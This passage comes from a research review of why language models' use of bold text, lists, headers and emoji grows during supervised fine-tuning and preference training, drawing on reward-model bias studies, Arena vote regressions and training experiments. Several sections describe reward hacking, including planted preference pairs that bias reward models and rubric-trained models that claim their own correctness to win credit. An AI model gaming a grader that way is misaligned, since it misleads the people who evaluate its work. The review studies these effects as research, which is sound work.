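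Even with complete counts, how much of the increase is attributed to each stage would depend on the scale. Suppose lists appear in 5% of a base model's answers, 27% of the SFT model's and 50% of the DPO model's. SFT adds 22 percentage points and DPO adds 23, so they contribute almost equally. In log-odds, the scale on which a constant reward bonus has a constant effect, SFT adds 1.95 and DPO adds 0.99, so about two-thirds of the increase comes from SFT.

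Researchers could fill much of this gap cheaply. Peng and colleagues used about 25 GPU-hours to generate their open-model answers and score texts with five reward models, and a markdown counter could process answers like these in minutes. Some existing checkpoints would also help to separate causes that usually come together:

| Checkpoints | Order of training | What a formatting count could test |
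|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, 70B and 405B | base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | whether the split between stages changes with model size |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | base, SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, final alignment | whether DPO still adds formatting when it comes after reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | base, reinforcement learning | whether formatting grows without SFT examples or preference pairs |

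*Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what models represent internally, used the last two sets for a different purpose. The Olmo 3 chat models need more care because their SFT stage starts from a reasoning model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the checkpoint labelled "SFT" is the product of two such stages.

For some recipes, even a complete set of checkpoints would not cleanly separate the formatting that comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from the formatting that comes from preference training. Meta's process for Llama 3 included rejection sampling, where a reward model selects examples for SFT. If that reward model scores bulleted responses higher, the selected examples will contain more bullets, and the increase would appear after SFT even though it came from the reward model.

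## How strongly do people, reward models and AI judges prefer formatted answers?

A reward model's preference for formatted answers affects how much formatting a chat model learns to use. Whether that preference is a fault depends partly on whether people share it. Researchers measure the preference in two main ways.

The simpler way to measure this preference is to compare how often a feature appears in the preferred and rejected answers in existing data. The data records real choices between real answers, but other differences between the answers can distort the comparison. Answers with bold text tend to be longer, and better models may use more bold text, so it could be more common in preferred answers even if it didn't influence any of the choices.

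The alternative is a stripping test, in which a researcher removes the feature from an answer and asks the judge which version is better. The words stay the same, so the judge's preference must come from the feature or from the editing. For example, a list without its markers may become a run of fragments that nobody would write, and the judge may be rejecting the fragments. The test also can't show how much the feature matters when two answers differ in content, as they usually do.

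The two methods can give very different figures for the same judge. Suppose that bold text adds 0.3 points to an answer's reward, and that other differences between two answers shift the gap in reward at random, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The answer with bold text then gets the higher reward in about 56% of pairs. In a stripping test nothing else differs, so it gets the higher reward every time. A win rate near 100% in a stripping test can therefore come from a small bonus, and the earlier conversion from win rate to reward does not apply to such tests.

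### What preferred answers contain

Zhang and colleagues compared how often each formatting feature appears in preferred and rejected answers in four datasets. The table gives the percentages. LMSYS-Arena contains 49,865 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in UltraFeedback and in AlpacaEval, which compares answers from 258 models with GPT-4's own. RLHFlow-Preference combines 700,000 pairs of answers from many open datasets, which used different kinds of labeller.

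| Dataset | Labeller | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena | people | 7.61 / 4.54 | 38.84 / 31.67 | 0.73 / 0.62 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 42.76 / 16.78 | 61.73 / 49.96 | 1.99 / 1.40 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 3.15 / 2.62 | 34.52 / 27.88 | 1.08 / 1.00 |
| RLHFlow-Preference | mixed | 2.40 / 1.74 | 14.99 / 10.77 | 0.49 / 0.61 |

These percentages set a lower limit on how often the feature wins when only one of the two answers has it. If $p_w$ is the share of preferred answers with the feature, $p_l$ the share of rejected answers with it, and $c$ the share of pairs where both have it, the win rate is

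$$\frac{p_w - c}{p_w + p_l - 2c}$$

When $p_w$ is larger than $p_l$, the win rate is lowest at $c = 0$. Bold text therefore won at least 63% of the human votes in which only one answer had it, and lists won at least 55%. The figure for lists is probably higher, because almost any model would answer some prompts with a list. If both answers had a list in 20% of the pairs, the win rate would be 62%.

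GPT-4's preference for bold text in AlpacaEval is 72% or more, but one of the two answers in every comparison there is GPT-4's own. If GPT-4 usually beat the weaker models on the list, most of the preferred answers are its own, and the gap partly reflects how GPT-4 formats its text. The gap for bold is much smaller in UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4 had to score each answer there for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, instead of giving one general verdict. The two datasets also contain answers from different models, which may explain part of the difference.

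Length complicates all of these figures. In the human votes the average winner had 192 words and the average loser 160.

The paper concludes that GPT-4 favours emoji and people do not. The human votes only weakly support the claim about people, since about 364 winning answers and 309 losing ones contained emoji, a difference of roughly two standard errors in emoji's favour. Emoji are so rare in these answers that even 50,000 votes are barely enough to show whether people prefer them.

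### What happens when only the formatting changes

For their stripping test, Zhang and colleagues collected seven small open chat models' answers to Chatbot Arena prompts. They built 200 pairs for each feature and had seven judges evaluate them. The win rates below count a tie as half a win.

| Judge | Type | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | prompted AI judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
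| Skywork-Critic | language model with training as a critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
| Pairwise model | compares two answers directly | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM | reward model that scores several qualities | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX | Bradley-Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias | FsfairX with extra training against other biases | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| Zephyr Beta | reward implied by a DPO model | 37.5% | 50% or 82% | 26.5% |

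With 200 pairs, a judge that had no preference would usually choose the formatted version between 43% and 57% of the time. ArmoRM therefore has no detectable preference about lists or emoji, though it scored the bold version higher in all but four pairs. Six of the seven judges preferred bold text. They disagreed more about emoji. Skywork-Critic almost always chose the version with emoji, while FsfairX chose it in 15% of pairs. A developer who replaced one of these reward models with another could unintentionally reverse whether training encourages or discourages emoji.

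The training data partly explains these preferences. FsfairX was trained on RLHFlow-Preference, where emoji are slightly more common in the rejected answers and bold text is slightly more common in the preferred ones. When the two versions of an answer differed only in formatting, those slight differences became win rates of 15% for emoji and 95.5% for bold, much as in the example with the 0.3-point bonus. Zephyr Beta fits this explanation less well. It favours the version without bold, even though bold text was slightly more common among the preferred answers in the UltraFeedback pairs used for its DPO training.

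The paper gives two conflicting figures for how often Zephyr Beta prefers lists. The summary of win rates has 50%, which would mean no preference, but the breakdown into wins, ties and losses has 82% wins and 18% losses, which would mean a strong one. The figures for GPT-4 Turbo and lists also disagree, but by less. The summary has 75.75%, while the breakdown has 44.5% wins and 53% ties, which makes 71% if each tie counts as half a win.

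GPT-4 Turbo rated over half of the list pairs as ties and chose the list in about 95% of the rest. Its preference for lists is consistent but often too weak to decide a pair. A reward model's scores almost never tie, so even a tiny difference counts as a full win. This makes its win rates look more extreme than those of an AI judge that can call a tie.

Standard benchmarks reveal little about these preferences. RewardBench, a widely used test, measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Zhang and colleagues found that in its chat category, just 1.44% of pairs have bold text only in the better answer, and none have it only in the worse answer. A reward model that always favoured bold text would therefore not score any lower in that category.

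### How little data it takes

Reward models can learn a strong preference for formatting from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues took UltraFeedback pairs, removed those containing the feature under study, and added pairs like those in the stripping test, with the formatted version as the winner. They then trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each mixture. The table gives the win rates after training.

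| Share of added pairs | Bold, after adding bold pairs | Lists, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The full set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. Most of the rise for lists came with the first 0.14%, which is 100 pairs or fewer, while the largest jump for bold text came between 0.35% and 0.7%. The paper reports one result per mixture, so part of the difference between the two curves may be due to chance.

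These added pairs have an unusually strong effect because the list is the only difference between the two answers, so it is the only thing the reward model can learn from. In an ordinary pair, a list may have nothing to do with why the answer won. The researchers also built the test pairs in the same way as the added ones, which makes it easy for the reward model to apply what it learned. The result therefore doesn't show that 500 ordinary preferences for bulleted answers would have the same effect.

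However, enough ordinary data can produce an equally strong preference. In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same training setup without deleting the formatted answers or adding any pairs. The resulting reward model favoured bold text in 89% of stripping pairs and lists in 92.5%. When they trained chat models against the reward models whose training data included added pairs, the chat models used more formatting too.

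### What people's votes show

Chatbot Arena has collected far more human judgements than any laboratory study, but its visitors compare answers that differ in everything. The usual remedy is regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the blog post in which Li and colleagues introduced the style adjustment mentioned earlier, starts from the Bradley-Terry model and adds terms for style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

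Each model has a strength $\beta$. For each style feature $k$, $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers divided by their total, then rescaled to a common scale, and $\gamma_k$ measures how much that difference moves the vote. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues repeated the analysis with an emoji count and a label for each chatbot's tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned the labels, which ranged from very negative to very positive.

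| Analysis | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, markdown only | not included | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 | not included |
| 2024, markdown and length | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 | not included |
| 2025, with tone and emoji | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 | −0.004 |

When two models are equally strong, a one-unit difference in lists gives the answer with more lists a 52.8% chance of winning if the regression ignores length, and a 50.8% chance if it includes length. A one-unit difference in length gives the longer answer a 56.2% chance. LMSYS therefore describes length as the dominant factor and markdown as secondary.

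Formatting may still matter to voters, because the regression can understate its effect. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, and the regression attributes most of the shared effect to length. If a model formats nearly every answer heavily, its strength term, $\beta$, also absorbs the benefit, and the style coefficients mainly reflect the battles where it formats more or less than usual.

An analysis without those strength terms finds a much larger effect. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) learned the features from the data instead of choosing them in advance. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to break these differences into a few recurring components, and a language model described each component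 in words. In the Arena data, one component was markdown formatting with headings, lists and bold text. After adjustment for length, an answer's win rate was 19 percentage points higher when it was the more formatted of the pair than when the other answer was, which amounts to a split of roughly 60 to 40.

Part of those 19 points may come from good models using markdown, since the regression doesn't account for which model wrote an answer. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, where content presumably decides more of the votes. Refusing a request had a larger effect, lowering the win rate by 31 points. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure any of these features caused people's choices, but that a model can learn a feature from the data either way.

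The emoji coefficient is close to zero, at −0.004, and changes only to −0.005 when Chen and colleagues leave out length and markdown. Very positive answers, however, beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Emoji and cheerfulness often occur together, so a model could gain votes with a cheerful style that includes emoji even if the emoji add nothing. The published coefficients have no error bars, so the small negative value is not good evidence that voters dislike emoji.

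Even small coefficients can change a ranking when models have similar scores. Adjusting for markdown alone raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 8th and dropped GPT-4o mini from a five-way tie for 6th place to 11th. Scale AI found a similar effect among users of its own chat application, who compare answers in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI's o3, which often sent plain text, rose from 9th to 5th after an adjustment for markdown. These users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they associate a wait with more careful thought, or that some unmeasured quality explains both the wait and the preference. The apparent preference for headers could have similar explanations.

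More recent evidence casts doubt on the role of length. *The State of HUMAINE*, a 2026 report by Prolific, which sells human evaluation, covers about 50,000 decisive votes by people in Britain and the United States. Wordier answers did slightly worse. There were about 2.5 times as many wins for more effective answers that had no help from length or flattery as for less effective answers that were longer or more flattering. This need not conflict with the Chatbot Arena result, because Chatbot Arena counts tokens and relies on volunteers, while Prolific recruited its participants and had AI models score these qualities over whole conversations. Neither length nor flattery is a measure of formatting, but if people have stopped rewarding length, headers and lists can no longer gain votes by making answers longer.

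Prolific also reports that the share of contests decided on surface qualities rose from 6.6% to nearly 9% as the models grew closer in substance. As in the stripping test, a small preference about style decides more outcomes when the answers differ less in content.

Chatbot Arena's operator, now called Arena, continues to correct its votes for biases. In May 2026 it added corrections for an answer's position on the screen and for models from the same developer as the one earlier in the conversation, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Since July 2026 it has also ranked models with reward models based on its users' votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. These rankings don't need new human votes, but if the training votes slightly favor one kind of answer, a reward model can pick that kind almost every time when the answers are otherwise similar.

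### When people and reward models judge the same pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models exaggerate human preferences by having people and models judge the same controlled pairs of answers to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer with more structure, and then rewrote that version to remove the added structure. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because both rewrites include any other changes GPT-4o makes when it edits.

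Four reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs on average, and people chose it about as often. People's preference for structure did not extend to padding or jargon. They chose a padded version in only 33.7% of pairs and a version full of jargon in 20.9%, while the reward models chose them in 60.1% and 47.5%. People and reward models disagreed less on structure than on any of the other four features in the study. Three AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, differed from people most on length and vagueness.

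The result is better evidence that reward models match people in how often they prefer structure than in which pairs they prefer it on. They disagreed with the human majority on 12.6% of the structure pairs, compared with about 15% elsewhere in the paper. Two judges who each picked the structured version at random 89.5% of the time would disagree on about 19%. With only around 95 usable pairs, the gap between 12.6% and 19% is modest evidence that reward models can tell when structure helps.

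People may also have cared more about structure in this study than they normally would. They were told to pay close attention to both content and formatting, and the answers they compared differed almost only in formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues themselves suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, where content varied freely, the structured answer won 65.5% of the time when the other had no structure.

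The published instruction for GPT-4o to undo the structure is to remove flattering language, which matches the instruction for the flattery pairs. This is probably a printing mistake, because if GPT-4o had received that instruction, both versions would have kept their lists, and a preference of nearly 90% would be hard to explain.

"More structured" could cover headers and bold text as well as lists, and the study cannot separate them. Its questions were single English sentences, and many could be answered well with a list. The judges in both stripping studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer models that have since replaced them may have weaker or stronger preferences.

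### Is the preference legitimate?

Formatting can make an answer more useful. A person following a recipe can find step 4 more quickly in a numbered list than in a paragraph, and headers let a reader skip what they already know. If people choose formatted answers for these reasons, a reward model that scores such answers higher has learned something true about what people need.

The opposing argument is that judges sometimes reward formatting instead of content. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, but switched to A once A had formatting. The first question is how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers reach 148.51 metres, but B is slightly more rigorous. The second is what the last word at the end of the world will be. B draws on religion, literature and philosophy, but loses to a version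 of A with bold text and a numbered list.

These reversals show that formatting can outweigh a difference in content that GPT-4 had recognized, but not how large that difference was. In the shadow example, the answers are almost equally good and B contains raw mathematical code that would be tiring to read, so preferring the clearly laid-out A seems reasonable. The second example is more troubling because the paper describes B as having greater depth. Two selected cases also can't show how often such reversals happen.

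The best available evidence on lists comes from people and reward models judging the same pairs of answers. People chose structure as often as the reward models did but rejected padding and jargon, so the reward models' preference for structure is not simply a fault in their training. For emoji, the evidence points towards a fault. GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic chose the emoji version in most pairs, whereas Arena voters were close to indifferent once the regression controlled for tone. These results come from different answers and methods, but it is hard to see how such a strong preference for emoji would help readers.

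The evidence on bold text is less clear. Nearly every judge favours it and people's votes lean towards it, but neither study that stripped formatting asked people to compare the same answer with and without bold. Its value must also depend on the answer. Bold key terms may help readers scan a long explanation, but a two-word reply needs no scanning, and "Arts & Culture" also won in bold.

Agreement with people doesn't fully settle whether formatting helps, because people may also be responding to how an answer looks. Researchers could test this by giving people the same answer with and without formatting and recording how quickly they find a fact, how well they follow the steps, and whether they notice a planted error. None of the studies above did this. If people preferred formatted answers but did no better on any of these measures, or missed more errors, their preference would be hard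 to defend as a training target.

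## What happens to formatting during preference optimization?

Formatting increased in every training run that Zhang and colleagues describe, but by very different amounts. With the same starting model and reward model, one training method led to bold text in 4% of answers and another led to bold text in 27%.

### Three methods from one starting model

The main comparison starts from Llama-3-8B-SFT, a supervised fine-tuned version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from the RLHF Workflow project. Zhang and colleagues chose it because Meta's own chat version already used a lot of bold text and lists. They took the prompts from UltraFeedback. Their reward model's training data included pairs planted to favor bold text and lists. In tests that compared responses with copies stripped of this formatting, the reward model chose the bold version 83% of the time and the list version 80%.

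Offline DPO used all 60,000 prompts at once, while iterative DPO used them in three rounds of 20,000. The reward model scored about 300,000 answers for each method, five per prompt. The paper does not give a total for PPO.

| Model | Reward model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model (start) | none | 0.37% | 26.96% |
| Offline DPO | planted preferences | 4.2% | 44.8% |
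| PPO | planted preferences | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | planted preferences | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| RLHFlow iterative DPO | other, more data | 41.5% | 48.74% |
| OpenRLHF PPO | other, more data | 7.85% | 57.44% |

The open-source projects RLHFlow and OpenRLHF trained their models from the same SFT model. Their reward models learned from more preference data, without planted pairs.

Among the three runs with planted preferences, PPO and iterative DPO ended with at least five times as much bold text as offline DPO. Only iterative DPO clearly produced more lists than offline DPO. PPO's lead on lists was 2.1 points, with a standard error of about 2.5 points on 805 prompts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that online methods, which keep training on fresh answers, produce more formatting than offline DPO. Their figures support this for bold text, but not for lists under PPO.

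Fresh answers may only partly explain the extra bold text, because iterative DPO also replaced the reference model after each round. The experiment changed both at once, so their effects can't be separated. PPO normally keeps its original reference model and still reached 22.7%, which suggests that replacing the reference model is not essential. But PPO's weaker KL penalty could also have increased its use of bold text.

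The two outside models show that a large rise does not require planted preferences. RLHFlow's model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any of the models trained on the planted reward model. The choice of reward model can also matter as much as the choice of method. The two PPO models differ by 15 percentage points in bold text, and the two iterative DPO models differ by about as much. Zhang and colleagues used the same code and settings as the outside projects, so the reward models are the most likely cause of these differences. Another possible cause is that the RLHF Workflow project subtracted a length penalty when it scored answers. This would discourage long lists more than bold text, which adds only a few asterisks. RLHFlow's model does have more bold text and fewer lists than the iterative DPO model with planted preferences.

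### When lists and bold text rose

Zhang and colleagues plot the shares during training but don't list the values. They write that after the first round of iterative DPO, the model had about as much formatting as offline DPO produced from three times the data. That would put lists at about 45% and bold text at about 4% after round one. Over 60% of the total increase in lists would then have come in the first of the three rounds, compared with only about 14% of the increase in bold text.

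A shortage of bold answers could explain the delay. DPO can teach a preference for bold text only if at least one of the sampled answers contains some. If the SFT model used bold text as rarely on the training prompts as it did on AlpacaEval, at most about 370 of the 20,000 prompts in round one had bold text in any of their five sampled answers. A policy that uses bold text in 4.2% of its answers would raise that number to as many as 3,900 in round two. Lists were more common from the start. The SFT model used them in 27% of answers, and at that rate up to 79% of the prompts in round one would have had at least one sample with a list.

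Zhang and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain amount of training data, adding more does not necessarily add formatting. They base this on the comparison between round one and offline DPO, where 40,000 extra pairs seem to have made little difference to formatting. But the extra pairs also barely changed the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, which was 20.72% after round one and 21.42% for offline DPO. So the model may have had little left to learn from the SFT model's answers, about formatting or anything else. The fixed reference model may also have limited offline DPO.

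Either explanation applies to offline DPO but may not apply to a model that trains on its own new answers. Rounds two and three added the same 40,000 prompts with fresh answers. Formatting kept increasing, and the win rate kept rising, to 28.34% and then 33.06%. Three rounds are too few to show where the growth in formatting would have stopped.

The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval more than tripled from 10.2% over the whole run, but other abilities changed much less. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76.9% to 80.5%, and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 63.4% to 62.8%. Part of the AlpacaEval gain may therefore come from GPT-4's preference for formatted answers, which the length adjustment doesn't correct for.

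### Starting from a model that already formats heavily

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from Meta's chat version of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-it, which had already been through preference training. It used bold text in about 43% of its answers and lists in about 57%. They applied offline DPO with four reward models. Three were trained on data with planted pairs: one for bold text, one for lists, and one for both. The fourth, the baseline, was trained on data with the formatted examples deleted and no planted pairs.

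Both features increased under all four reward models. Compared with the baseline, the reward model with planted bold pairs raised bold text more, and the one with both kinds of pair raised both features more. The paper plots these results but does not give the exact values.

The baseline result is the most surprising, because in stripping tests this reward model had only a slight preference for bold text and almost none for lists. Answers with lists may have other qualities that it did reward, such as length or thoroughness, in which case training towards those qualities would also produce more lists. Deleting formatted examples from a reward model's training data is therefore not enough to stop formatting from increasing.

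Best-of-n sampling increased formatting less than might be expected. Llama-3-8B-it wrote up to 256 answers to each prompt, and the reward model with both kinds of planted pair picked the best. Choosing from 256 answers instead of one raised the share with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. If every answer had an independent 43% chance of containing bold text and the reward model always picked a bold one, the share would have been close to 100%. Either most prompts lead the model to use the same layout every time, or the bonus for bold text is small compared with the effect of other differences between real answers, or both. The shares also rose with the number of answers under the other three reward models, including the baseline.

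Zhang and colleagues say they lacked the resources to train larger models. They report one run per setting, with few checkpoints, and did not track emoji during training.

### A record at every fifth step

In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept a much finer record, counting headers, bold spans and list markers in answers to 500 held-out prompts every five training steps. Their smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, had already been through 600 steps of reinforcement learning in the setup of the group's earlier paper, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026). By then, its average answer was about 500 tokens long and contained 16.5 headers or bold spans and 15.5 list markers.

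At that point the researchers retrained the reward model on pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, with labels that favoured the formatted version either more or less than before. They then continued training the chat model with the retrained reward model. A control run continued from the same chat model with a reward model whose preferences they had not changed.

When the new reward model gave more reward for headers and bold text, their number rose relative to the control and levelled off within about 50 steps. In a longer experiment of 400 steps, the researchers raised the reward for list markers as well, and tried three strengths of KL penalty. They fitted this curve to the number of extra formatting elements per answer, compared with the control:

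$$\Delta s(t) = A\,\big(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\big)$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps since the change, $A$ is the level at which the rise stops, and $\tau$ is the number of steps the rise takes to cover 63% of the distance to $A$.

| KL penalty (β) | Final extra elements per answer (A) | Steps to 63% of the rise (τ) | Extra elements per step at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |
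| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |

Formatting began to grow at about the same speed under all three penalties, but with a weaker penalty it grew for longer and reached a higher level. In theory, halving the penalty should double the final level, but in the table it rose by only 54% with one halving and 23% with the other. Wang and colleagues conjecture that something else in training also holds the model near its starting point, perhaps the algorithm's limits on each update.

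The curve shows the effect of the new reward model, so it can level off while total formatting continues to grow. With the weakest penalty, answers under the new reward model averaged 51.9 formatting elements. Subtracting the 7.4 extra elements leaves about 44 for the control, which seems to have gained about 12 per answer since the experiment began, even though its reward model's preferences had not changed. The weaker penalty probably explains much of this increase, because the first 600 steps had used a stronger penalty of 0.005. With a penalty of 0.01, the same subtraction gives an increase of only about 3.

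Longer answers explain little of the new reward model's effect on formatting. According to a rough fit, it added only about 24 tokens per answer under the weakest penalty, or about 5% of the original length. The number of formatting elements rose by about 17% relative to the control.

The researchers also tested replacing the reward model with a better one, as developers often do. The original was trained on 3,000 preference pairs, and the three replacements on 20,000 or 80,000. None had planted preferences, but formatting and length increased under all three. So did scores from two stronger reward models, which the researchers used as a measure of true quality. This suggests that formatting can increase while answers improve. However, the stronger reward models also reward formatting. Removing headers and bold text from an answer lowered the scores they gave by 0.31 standard deviations on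 average, compared with 0.17 for the original reward model.

### How well stripping tests predict the change

Wang and colleagues also compared two ways of forecasting the effect of a new reward model before any training. One uses the fall in an answer's score in a stripping test. The other uses ordinary answers from the current policy, scored by both the old and the new reward model:

$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\big]$$

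Here $f$ is the number of times the feature appears in an answer, and $\Delta r$ is the new reward model's score minus the old one's. $\mathrm{Cov}_x$ is the covariance across answers to the same prompt, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages it over prompts. The constant $\kappa$ reflects how far training moves the policy. The formula predicts more bullets if, among answers to the same prompt, those with more bullets tend to gain more from the change of reward model.

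The bullets need not cause the higher scores. Suppose a model gives two answers to a prompt equally often, a thorough one with 10 bullets and a brief one with none. A new reward model that rewards only thoroughness raises the thorough answer's score by 1 and leaves the other unchanged. Removing the bullets would not change its scores, so a stripping test predicts no change, but the covariance is 2.5, so the formula predicts more bullets.

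Both methods predicted the direction of change correctly in all 20 cases where a method's forecast was consistent across the six starting models. They differed in how well they predicted the size of the change after about 200 steps. The table gives the share of the change each method explained.

| What changed | Forecast from stripping | Forecast from covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 87% | 71% |
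| List markers | 66% | 91% |
| Answer length | 7% | 84% |
| All three together | 50% | 82% |

A stripping test therefore works well for headers and bold text, fairly well for lists, and hardly at all for length. These figures come from small models that averaged about 32 formatting elements per answer. A model that rarely uses bold text would be harder to test, because too few of its answers would contain any.

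### Emoji in Meta's chat models

Training can also increase emoji use by rewarding features that accompany emoji, even when it doesn't reward the emoji themselves. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, the researchers deleted all emoji from answers before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emoji per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

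Nie and colleagues attribute the rise in emoji to the conversations used as prompts. A chat model tends to copy the style of earlier messages, so it is more likely to use emoji if those messages contain them. This explains why a model would use emoji at all, but it less easily explains why the model would use more of them after 120 steps on the same kind of prompt. The reward model may instead have given higher scores to cheerful wording, which often comes with emoji and would still score higher without them. A second run with emoji deleted from the earlier messages would help decide between these explanations, but they do not report one.

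The experiment gives only a starting and a final value, for a product built for social conversation, but it is still useful evidence that a reward model can increase the use of emoji even when its input never contains any. Nie and colleagues also monitored formatting after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning for each version of the product, but they publish the results only by version. The share of answers with emoji spiked similarly in versions 11 and 12. Version 12 was over-optimized, as one reward model scored it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, yet people did not use the product more. Version 11 was one of the most successful updates, so a spike in emoji was not in itself a sign that training had gone too far.

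### Formats that spread to other prompts

Preference training can also make a model favor one format even when the prompt asks for another. Wang, Shi and colleagues noticed this while training models for commercial products, and they describe it in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). By format they mean a kind of text, such as an article, an advertisement or a poem, but their explanation could also apply to markdown.

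In the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two rewards matters, so adding a constant $C(x)$ to the reward of every answer to prompt $x$ doesn't change the predicted preferences. The constant can take any value and can differ between prompts. This would be harmless if it depended only on the prompt, but a reward model scores the prompt and answer together. If all the answers to a certain kind of prompt look alike, the reward model may tie the constant partly to their shared appearance. Reinforcement learning then produces combinations of prompts and answer styles that were missing from the preference data. For example, if requests for scientific articles happened to have a high constant, a model might gain reward by answering a request for an advertisement with an article.

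Wang, Shi and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a technology article at −3.01 and an advertisement at −3.15. After the constant was estimated and subtracted, the advertisement ranked first. The original gap of 0.14 corresponds to a win rate of only 53%. This single example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it matters.

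For markdown, the equivalent would be a reward model that learns from how-to questions to give numbered steps high scores, and then also gives them extra reward in a condolence note. Separate counts for each type of prompt would reveal whether formatting spreads this way, but the studies by Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues report only averages over all their prompts.

### Training with rubrics and correct answers

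Developers also train models on rewards that do not come from comparing answers. For example, an AI judge can check an answer against each criterion in a list, called a rubric. In principle, a rubric that does not mention layout gives no direct reward for it. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that satisfying a rubric can make answers worse overall. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of medical prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. The comparison does not show whether formatting contributed to this difference.

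*OPD Before RL* (2026) tracked a surface habit other than markdown during rubric training, counting answers that referred to the rubric or described their own correctness, structure or length. These became more common as reinforcement learning went on, and after 600 steps a keyword search flagged 75.2% of answers. In another run, which started from a model prepared differently, the same search flagged only 1.7%.

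The model with the habit had first been trained by supervised fine-tuning on answers that a teacher wrote to satisfy the rubric. The other had learned by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model guides it. When the judge was told not to give credit for such claims alone, the first model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second model's barely changed. How a model is trained before reinforcement learning can therefore strongly affect whether a surface habit grows. No comparable experiment seems to exist for headers or bold text.

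Rewards for correct answers can also affect layout. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), researchers trained a model on mathematics problems and measured patterns in its internal activity. One pattern that responds to paragraph breaks had a 0.93 correlation with the reward during training, and two that respond to line breaks and markdown structure had correlations of 0.88. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly, so this does not show that markdown earned the reward. The reward also required answers in a particular format, and much of the measured improvement came from learning that format. On a second set of problems, accuracy rose by 13 percentage points under strict marking but by only 3 when marking ignored the format.

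## Why do some formatting features grow more than others, and when does growth stop?

Which formatting feature grows more can depend on whether growth is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. When Zhang and colleagues put their SFT model through three rounds of iterative DPO, bold text and lists each gained 27 to 29 percentage points. But bold text started in 0.37% of answers and lists in 27%, so bold text became 73 times as common while lists doubled.

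Log-odds are a better scale for measuring growth, based on the KL-penalized objective, and several toy models from 2026 suggest how long a feature should take to grow. These sources are about reinforcement learning in general. The calculations below that apply them to formatting are new, as are all the log-odds calculated from published percentages.

### How far a feature can rise

Suppose that every answer to a prompt either has bold text or doesn't, and that the reward model gives each bold answer $D$ points more than each plain one. The reference model uses bold text in a share $p_0$ of its answers and the policy in a share $p$. Apart from a constant, the KL-penalized objective is then

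$$J(p) = pD - \beta\left[p\log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

At the best value of $p$, the slope of $J$ is zero:

$$D - \beta\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right) = 0$$

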